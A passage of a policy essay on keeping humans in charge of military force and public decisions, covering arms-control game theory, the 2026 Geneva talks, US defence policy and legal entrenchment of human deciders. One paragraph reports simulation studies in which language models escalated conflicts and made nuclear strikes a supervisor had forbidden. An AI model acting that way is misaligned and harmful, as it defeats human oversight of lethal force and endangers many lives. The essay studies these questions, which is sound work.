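Deciding in advance whether to switch to automatic mode can require judgment. Suppose automatic mode raises the chance of stopping a missile from 50 to 80 per cent, and a hit would kill 40 sailors. Automatic mode then saves an average of 12 lives per attack. Suppose too that each hour in this mode carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of shooting down a passing aircraft. The captain also has to consider which aircraft are likely to be nearby. If the aircraft shot down would be an airliner with 200 people on board, and every life counts equally,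 the switch is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack in that hour is above 1 in 600. If it would be a military jet with a crew of two, the threshold is 1 in 60,000.

Several of the disasters came from decisions made in advance. The *Stark*'s crew left its gun on standby. Whoever set Patriot's criteria before the war made them broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The commanders who kept launchers on standby relied on an officer remembering what "ready" would do. Better decisions might have prevented all three without requiring anyone to think faster. The *Vincennes* is the exception, since its crew made the fatal mistake in the last four minutes.

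Human judgment can therefore remain effective at this level even where nobody could review each shot, but how much of it remains depends on the limits. A commander who allows automatic fire for 20 minutes in one direction has considered roughly what the machine will encounter, whereas leaving it on for six months is a single decision about thousands of situations that nobody foresaw. The limits are also easy to widen, because each extension looks small and after a quiet month the last one seems to have been safe.

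Software could also advise on when to switch modes. A captain might come to accept its recommendation as routinely as a caseworker signs a drafted letter, and the decision made in advance would then pass to the software too. But the captain would usually have hours to question the recommendation, and to make the captain's judgment count, a navy could require the captain to write an assessment before seeing the software's.

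## Whether rival states can agree to keep humans deciding on force

A navy that makes its captains approve each shot may worry that enemy captains no longer have to. Insurers who worry that their competitors have dropped human approval can ask a legislature to require it of everyone, but no legislature can bind the United States, China and Russia, so these states can only bind one another by agreement. If such agreements fail, the part of premise 6 about military rivals holds, and so does premise 7's claim that treaties cannot protect the human decider for long.

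### A game with two states

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to keep human approval for every strike or drop it. Dropping it makes a state's forces faster, so if only one state does so, it gains an advantage worth s and the other loses s. But weapons that fire without approval might start a war that nobody wanted. Each state that drops approval therefore also leaves both worse off by r, the chance of such a war multiplied by the damage it would do.

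If s is 4 and r is 1, these are the results compared with both states keeping approval:

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B 3 |
| A drops approval | A 3, B −5 | A −2, B −2 |

A does better by dropping approval whether B keeps it (3 rather than 0) or drops it (−2 rather than −5). B faces the same choice, so both drop it and end up at −2, when they could both have had 0. Promising to keep approval doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking the promise whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

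An agreement could still be worth having because both states prefer 0 to −2. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who treated war as a game in which both sides can lose at once, so both can gain from limits.

Both states will keep human approval if accidents do enough harm. A state that drops approval gains an advantage s but suffers accident harm r, whatever its rival does, so neither state benefits from dropping it if r is larger than s. For example, if s is 4 and r is 5, a state that drops approval alone gets −1 instead of 0, so it would keep its human deciders even without a treaty.

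Restraint can also be stable when r is smaller than s, provided each state can see what the other is doing. Suppose A secretly drops approval, and B finds out in time with probability d and drops it too. A then gets −2r instead of s − r, so on average cheating is worth

(1 − d)(s − r) − 2dr

This is negative, and A does better to keep its word, when

d > (s − r) / (s + r)

| Speed advantage (s) | Cost of accidental war (r) | Chance of discovery needed |
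|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 78% |
| 4 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 5 | None |

Even when discovery is likely enough, a state that expects its rival to drop human approval anyway should drop it first. The states need some reason to believe that both will start by keeping it, and a public commitment can help provide one.

A country fighting for survival values speed far more than one at peace. States also disagree about accidents. An officer who thinks software identifies aircraft better than a crew does will expect fewer accidents if human approval is not required. If the first premise of the erosion argument is true of weapons, s goes up, r goes down, and restraint requires a higher chance of discovery.

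That officer may be overlooking accidents in which two automated forces react to each other faster than anyone can step in. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models made decisions for simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden. These models are now old and the scenarios were invented, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large r is today, but they show that a system can be good at its task and still escalate.

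### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors have sometimes had easy ways to detect cheating with nuclear missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from the outside. Their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a radiation detector. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent to such physical measurements, which any trained expert can check.

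Human approval is especially hard to verify. A Patriot battery looks the same whether or not a person has to approve each engagement. An inspector who reads the software can't know whether the army will change it after the inspection. Full access would also show the inspector's government which targets the system looks for and how to fool it, so few armies would allow it.

A state could also obey the wording by having an officer approve each target on a screen in two seconds. An inspector who only checked that a human approves every strike would find no violation. To find out whether the officer's judgment changes anything, the inspector would need the kind of evidence that regulators struggle to get from employers in their own countries.

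Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing internally. Fujimoto and Benz say it cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Better interpretability would help a state judge whether a weapon is safe, but it wouldn't settle whether a person must approve the weapon's shots, because approval happens outside the network.

Rivals can sometimes tell from a distance that no human approved a shot. If a battery fires half a second after detecting a target, nobody had time to approve it. But rivals would usually see this only in combat, when it may be too late to respond, and a state can slow its systems down during exercises to hide this. It would be easier to check a limit on something visible, such as the number of attack drones a ship may carry. Such a limit would not reserve any decision for a human, but it would reduce what a state could gain by automating.

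Governments can also try confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact instead of limits on weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A government could use such a channel to explain an accidental strike before the other side retaliated. In the model this lowers r, but it also means each state gains more by dropping human approval, because an accident does less harm. The channel is still worth having, because accidents can happen even when humans approve every strike.

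Verification doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last, either. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads and provided for inspections, expired in February 2026.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The main negotiations over autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The parties can reach agreement when they have little to give up. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, a weapon that armies had not come to depend on.

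The parties began a review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged them to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Diplomats had expected it to challenge the practice of letting observer organisations speak (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations continued informally to get around its veto (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

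A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording then changed:

| Time | Task proposed for the next two years |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or perhaps an "instrument" |
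| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Agree on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Russia also objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which Guterres had asked for, and the final text left them out. A group of government experts will report in 2028. The instrument may or may not be binding, and Russia or the United States can veto it.

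The United States had proposed five more years of talks about voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Løvold holds the Americans and Russians jointly responsible for weakening the text, but diplomats quoted in the *Guardian* said the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept while the Russians were filibustering.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, Stanciuc reports. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. China was more open to a protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage. But if China expected Russia to block a protocol, it could support one without ending up bound by it, so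 its position in Geneva is weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own forces.

These positions mostly fit the model. New Zealand and Panama would give up little by renouncing autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel have invested heavily in military AI. Ukraine is an exception. It is fighting a drone war, yet Bot Mutiny lists it among the states willing to consider a protocol. A protocol that also bound Russia might help Ukraine more than it hurt.

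Campaigners were disappointed. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, complained of a "watered-down mandate". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement".

The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Her objection would still apply if AI became much better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, but it may not persuade a government that is mainly worried about losing a war.

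Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told NPR that criminals and armed groups can buy or build autonomous weapons. No treaty between governments can make these groups leave decisions about force to humans. But that doesn't require an army to stop leaving these decisions to humans, especially for attacks where a person has time to decide.

Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty must now look outside the convention. States did this for the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia. This supports premise 7, because they gave up a rule when their military need for the weapon grew. But more than 150 countries stayed in. A treaty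 on autonomous weapons might likewise last among states that face no serious threat but fail to bind the states most likely to use the weapons.

### Why restraint may hold for nuclear launch

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The agreement is a statement rather than a treaty, with no inspections or penalties.

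An agreement to keep humans deciding on nuclear launches may hold, because automatic launch would bring a state little benefit and an accident could be catastrophic. A state whose submarines can retaliate after an attack does not have to fire within seconds, so automatic launch would add little to its deterrent. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. If the Soviet Union had let a computer retaliate on that warning, it might have started a nuclear war.

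When r is larger than s, each state has its own reason to keep a human in charge and doesn't need to verify what its rival does. The agreement was therefore easier to reach than one on drones, but it also required less of both countries.

Speed matters more to a government that fears losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike. A law North Korea passed in 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. Officers following standing orders, rather than a computer, could be the ones to launch it, but the law shows why a small nuclear power might see more benefit in automation than the United States or China does.

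The larger powers could also leave the decision to a human whose judgment counts for little. A president may have only minutes to respond to a warning. If an AI system interprets the radar data, estimates the size of the attack and ranks the possible responses, it may settle most of the decision before the president hears of the attack. Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon has made it a priority to integrate nuclear command and communications into a wider network that uses AI to analyse information for commanders. The president would still give the order, as the 2024 statement requires. To protect the president's judgment as well, the two countries would need to agree on how much of the analysis AI may do, and neither could easily check that the other complied.

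After a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agreement between President Trump and Xi that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

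The agreement, as Bessent describes it, requires very little. A president who orders a month of air strikes has been involved in launching a major operation, even if drones then choose every target. Perhaps that is why Trump could accept it in the same week that American diplomats opposed binding rules in Geneva. The United States, China and Russia also promised that week to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no timetable or new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

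### American limits under pressure

Without a treaty, each state has to rely on its own rules to keep humans deciding on force. Directive 3000.09 is only Pentagon policy, but in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would write much of it into law.

The Arms Control Association reports that the draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds detail. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military must keep records of how the weapon selected its targets and collect data on failures and near misses. These requirements would make it easier for Congress to see how much people decide. But they don't require anyone to approve each strike, so a weapon with a person on the loop could meet them.

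The draft goes further on nuclear weapons and bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still do most of the analysis behind a president's decision.

The committee also encouraged the automation it proposed to regulate. In its draft, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and calls for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

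A committee draft is not binding until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final bill.

The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has started work on an Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress. He announced plans on 30 September for the command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Creating such a command requires legislation, but a Pentagon memo of 30 November says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act, according to Vincent. The memo sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander to Trump and calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October.

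The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. This could make human approval of strikes harder to maintain, even though it doesn't change who approves them. Suppose an army has one operator for every 20 drones. If checking a target takes 30 seconds and all 20 drones find one at once, the last drone waits ten minutes for an answer. A commander could hire more operators, accept the delay or let the drones attack without approval. The army can keep human approval only if it budgets for operators when it decides how many drones to buy.

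Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried by contract to keep the military from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused. Pentagon officials argued that the law and their own policies already dealt with these dangers and that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

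Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Anthropic's stated reason for the limit on weapons was mainly accuracy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons might eventually prove important for national defence. Unlike the Red Cross's objection, this reason no longer applies if the models become reliable enough.

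A customer can also easily get around a supplier's refusal if it can buy from a competitor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic, and said that the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force. AI companies therefore face a version of the two-state game, because a company that insists on a stricter limit may lose the contract to a competitor that accepts a looser one. Congress could end that competition by writing the limit into law for every supplier, but it cannot legislate for Russia or China.

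## Protecting reserved decisions by statute and constitution

Congress can bind every insurer, employer and agency in the United States, though not those in Russia, and other legislatures can do the same in their own countries. A rule that applies to all competitors removes much of the pressure to replace human decision-makers with AI. But the next legislature can repeal the rule, and according to premise 7, no legal device will prevent repeal for long.

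Supporters of a rule can try to protect it through entrenchment, which means making it harder to repeal than an ordinary law.

### How entrenchment works

The usual way to protect a reserved decision is to write the rule into a constitution that a simple majority of legislators cannot change. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Swiss cantons put every change to their constitutions to a popular vote.

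Requiring a larger majority to repeal a rule mainly delays its repeal. Suppose 40 per cent of legislators want to let software decide benefit claims alone, and the share rises by 3 percentage points a year as AI improves. They could repeal an ordinary law after a little over three years, but a rule that needs a two-thirds vote would last nearly nine. If support levelled off at 60 per cent, the two-thirds rule would survive indefinitely. So premise 7 is right about such rules only if support for repealing them keeps growing.

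An entrenched rule also needs a court that will enforce it. Through judicial review, judges can strike down or limit a statute that conflicts with the constitution, even if the constitution never mentions computers. In 2018 France let public agencies automate more of their decisions about individuals. Its Constitutional Council upheld the change on the condition that no agency base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. A later court could narrow that limit because judges, not voters, created it.

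Campaigners in Zurich are now trying the same approach. In August 2026 they asked Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court to review a cantonal police law. According to Digitale Gesellschaft's *«Minority Report» in Zürich* (2026), the law lets police use opaque AI to combine sensitive data and calculate probabilities about people.

Rules also last longer when an organised group has a stake in them. California's doctors' association sponsored the state's 2024 law on insurance denials, and social workers in Illinois backed that state's limits on AI therapy. Unions play a similar role in Europe. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the EU's planned changes would weaken the data rights that Uber drivers have used to defend themselves against the company.

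A profession shrinks if AI takes over its work, so its support for a rule that reserves decisions for humans may be weakest when the rule most needs defending. Professions also defend rules that mainly protect their fees. A doctors' association would probably oppose automated prescriptions whether or not they harmed patients.

### What has happened to the rules so far

| Date | Rule or proposal | Current position |
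|---|---|---|
| 1978 | France forbids courts to base a judgment of someone's conduct on automated profiling | Still law |
| September 2024 | California requires a clinician to make any denial of care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
| June 2025 | Britain relaxes its limits on automated decisions | Main changes in force since February 2026 |
| August 2025 | Illinois forbids AI to provide therapy | In force since August 2025 |
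| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR | Under negotiation |
| November 2025 | Zurich votes on a constitutional clause about human deciders | Rejected |
| 2026 | Utah lets AI renew prescriptions without a doctor | Expanded by October 2026 |
| 2025–26 | Members of Congress try to override state AI laws | Still a draft in September 2026 |

The French rule has lasted 48 years as an ordinary statute. The same 1978 law stopped agencies from basing decisions about people's conduct solely on automated profiling, but parliament loosened that part in 2018. The rule for courts may have survived because courts decide fewer cases than agencies do and have less to gain from automating them. For most of those years, though, no software could have written a passable judgment, so there was little temptation to relax the rule until recently.

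California's law lets insurers use software to approve care, but only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Illinois bans some uses of AI in therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, but lets therapists use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. It also lets AI draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, so for treatment plans the law requires only human approval, and professionals could end up signing plans without properly reviewing them.

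EU law can entrench a rule only while a country is bound by that law. While Britain followed EU law, Parliament could not rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. That protection ended with the Brexit transition at the end of 2020, and an ordinary Act relaxed the rule less than five years later. Decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, still face tighter limits.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would change Article 22 to let a company automate a decision that a contract requires, even if a human could have made it. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. The member states' early compromise left out the Article 22 change, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing article remains in force.

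State and federal laws do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah allowed a trial without repealing any law. State officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, reports that the board wanted the trial halted. The trial expanded instead, and by October four companies had pilots and two large health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

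Requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal would not have stopped this, because the officials never needed a repeal. A legislature that wants a rule to last also has to decide who may waive it and what happens if a regulator declines to enforce it.

Congress could remove many state rules at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass such a ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed to override state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions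 and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Which state laws a federal statute overrides depends heavily on its wording. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the House draft as covering state laws "related to AI development". A state law about who may deny a medical claim might survive because it regulates insurers rather than developers. State drafters can improve its chances by writing it as a licensing rule for a medical decision instead of a rule about AI. Even so, federal law has long kept states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, so California's law never covered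 patients in those plans. Moving the rule into the state constitution would not help, because a valid federal statute overrides state constitutions too.

Most of these rules are less than three years old, so we can't yet tell whether reservation rules can last for decades. Some legislatures have kept making new ones while others have loosened theirs, and Congress has found it surprisingly hard to override the states. Some rules, including California's SB 947 and Colorado's AI law, were weakened before they applied to anyone.

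The loosening also came without proof that AI decides better. Britain's government promoted its Act as good for growth, and the Commission wants to cut costs. Premise 6 therefore explains this record better than premises 1 to 3, and evidence of AI's mistakes may not be enough to keep a rule whose opponents object mainly to its cost.

### Constitutional texts that name a human decider

Very few constitutional texts guarantee a human decision-maker, and no national constitution seems to do so explicitly. The nearest attempts are in Switzerland, where Geneva in 2023 and Neuchâtel in 2024 added a right to "digital integrity" to their constitutions, each with over 90 per cent of the vote, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. Those provisions cover matters such as data misuse and the right to live offline. A federal proposal, reproduced in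 datenrecht.ch's *Bendahan Parliamentary Initiative (22.479)*, would only have added "digital" to the existing right to physical and mental integrity. The lower house rejected it in December 2023 by 118 votes to 65.

Zurich's Pirate Party went further and collected signatures for a constitutional right not to be judged by a machine. A committee of the cantonal parliament considered this too absolute. It proposed instead that a natural person, and not solely an algorithm, should "as a rule" make decisions that restrict constitutional rights (Kantonsrat Zürich, 2025, *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden vom 11. April 2025*). Both versions needed a constitutional amendment and a compulsory popular vote (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2025, *Kantonale Volksinitiative für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität und Gegenvorschlag des Kantonsrates*).

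In the Kantonsrat Zürich's debate on the *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025), Roman Schmid of the Swiss People's Party argued that limiting automation would cost a lot and raise expectations the canton could not meet. Benjamin Krähenmann, a Green member, argued that nobody can follow how an algorithm reaches its decisions, so a human should always make the final one. Krähenmann pointed to Geneva and Neuchâtel and predicted a crushing defeat for the opponents in a popular vote.

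Parliament rejected the initiative by 170 votes to 5 and backed the milder version by 100 to 75 (University of Fribourg, *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025*, 2025). Voters then rejected both (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025). The ballot combined the question of human deciders with surveillance, information security and offline services, so the result doesn't clearly show what people think about any one of them. The defeat does show that the threshold that makes a rule hard to repeal also makes it hard to adopt.

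Older constitutions reserve some decisions for humans indirectly, by giving them to judges or juries. These clauses were not written with machines in mind, but a government that wanted software to return criminal verdicts would have to deal with them first.

### The Zurich clause against three threats

Parliament's version is the best available model, although it was only an instruction to draft an article. The article would have been fairly hard to amend, since removing it would have taken another popular vote. But a bare majority of voters could have removed it, and Swiss federal law overrides cantonal constitutions.

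Narrow interpretation is a bigger danger. The phrase "as a rule" permits exceptions without limiting them. A court might also hold that refusing a benefit doesn't restrict a constitutional right, which would exclude much of what a welfare office does from the clause. The clause would not cover private decisions at all, because relations between private parties are a federal matter, so it would not have helped a courier or a bank customer. Drafters could list the decisions they mean and require a statute for each exception. Alexander Barclay, Geneva's delegate for digital policy, warned Swissinfo against such precision because technology changes too fast for a rigid definition.

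The clause protects least when the human only signs. A caseworker who approves 120 drafted decisions a day is a natural person, and the agency can claim that the algorithm did not decide alone. A stronger text might require a person "with the time, evidence and authority to decide otherwise". Judges could then ask how many files each caseworker handles. But courts are reluctant to set staffing levels, and even with the clause in the constitution, an ordinary majority could cut the budget for caseworkers.

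The American jury shows how far legal protection and actual practice can diverge, even without AI. The Sixth Amendment has guaranteed a jury trial in criminal cases since 1791, but in 2022 only about 2 per cent of defendants in federal criminal cases went to trial. Most pleaded guilty, partly because they risked a much longer sentence if they insisted on a trial and lost. This change required no constitutional amendment, because the law allowed prosecutors and defendants to use guilty pleas as an easier alternative to trial.

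### The case against entrenchment

If AI decides better, entrenching a human decider prevents later voters from correcting a mistake that may kill people. Suppose a health service makes 100,000 decisions a year about which patients need an urgent scan, and AI alone gets 99 per cent of them right. Reviewers cost $60 an hour and take 12 minutes to review each file, or 1.2 seconds if they only sign it.

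| Who reviews the AI's decisions | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | $0 |
| A careful reviewer who overrides too often | 700 | 1,300 | 1,600 | $1.2 million |
| A careful reviewer who overrides well | 700 | 300 | 600 | $1.2 million |
| A reviewer who only signs | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | $2,000 |

If one error in 50 is fatal, reviewers who override too often cause 12 more deaths a year than the AI would alone, while those who override well prevent 8. In the earlier example, a two-thirds threshold delayed repeal by about five and a half years, which would cause more than 60 extra deaths if reviewers overrode too often.

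People who entrench such a rule today can't know which kind of reviewer they will get, but they can expect the benefit of good reviewers to shrink as the AI improves. If the AI reaches 99.9 per cent accuracy, it makes 100 errors, and even a perfect reviewer could prevent only 2 deaths.

Reserving a decision for humans can also make it less fair. In the New York bail study, the simulated algorithm could sharply reduce jailing without more missed court dates, and could also reduce racial disparities. A constitutional right to a human bail judge would keep in jail some defendants whom the algorithm would release.

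Someone who defends human judges for the sake of mercy or democratic authority may accept these harms, as societies accept that juries sometimes err, but that defence doesn't cover a rule whose only purpose was accuracy. Repealing too early also does harm, because an agency that has lost its skilled decision-makers may need years to train new ones, while it can dismiss unnecessary reviewers in months. This difference is a reason to make repeal slow, but not nearly impossible. Sweden, for example, changes its fundamental laws by two parliamentary votes with a general election between them, which gives voters a say and requires only ordinary majorities.

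### Alternatives to entrenchment

A sunset clause does the opposite of entrenchment. The rule expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, so opponents can end it by blocking renewal. Congress let its ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Sunsets suit rules that rest on a temporary weakness of AI, such as poor performance on rare diseases. They make little sense for rules that protect mercy or democratic control, because the reasons for those rules are not temporary.

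Periodic review leaves the rule in force but makes the legislature look at the evidence, say every five years. A useful review has to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, but a strict ban on automated decisions prevents anyone from collecting data on AI alone. The legislature could allow supervised trials on a small random share of cases, with independent researchers judging the results. Utah's experiment could serve this purpose if the state treated it as a test that AI might fail. A trial that keeps expanding over the medical board's objections looks more like a step toward a handover to AI that is hard to reverse.

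A government could also reserve fewer decisions and fund them properly. Suppose it makes 10 million decisions a year about individuals, and a full-time official works 1,650 hours a year.

| What people review | Time per decision | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 million decisions | 12 minutes | About 1,200 |
| 50,000 decisions to detain someone or remove a child | 2 hours | About 60 |

Each decision in the smaller group gets ten times as long, at a twentieth of the total cost. The group covers the uses of state power where the arguments from mercy and gradual disempowerment are strongest. However, a person may never review a mistaken refusal of benefits unless the claimant appeals. Officials can also divide a grave decision into lesser ones, for example by letting software choose which families to investigate before a judge sees a case.

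A legislature could instead let the machine decide individual cases and reserve for people the power to change its instructions or switch it off. One human decision about how much hardship excuses a missed deadline would then apply to thousands of claimants, and people could take weeks to make it. Their judgment would change far more outcomes than a caseworker who alters 2 letters in 1,000. This arrangement fits the argument from democratic authority well, provided the public can see the instructions and check that the system follows them, but it would not help a claimant who wants to explain their own case to a person.

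The power to switch off a system is of little use if nothing can replace it. The legislature would have to pay for trained staff or a separate system as a backup, and could require the agency to show that the backup works by running one office on it for a week each year.
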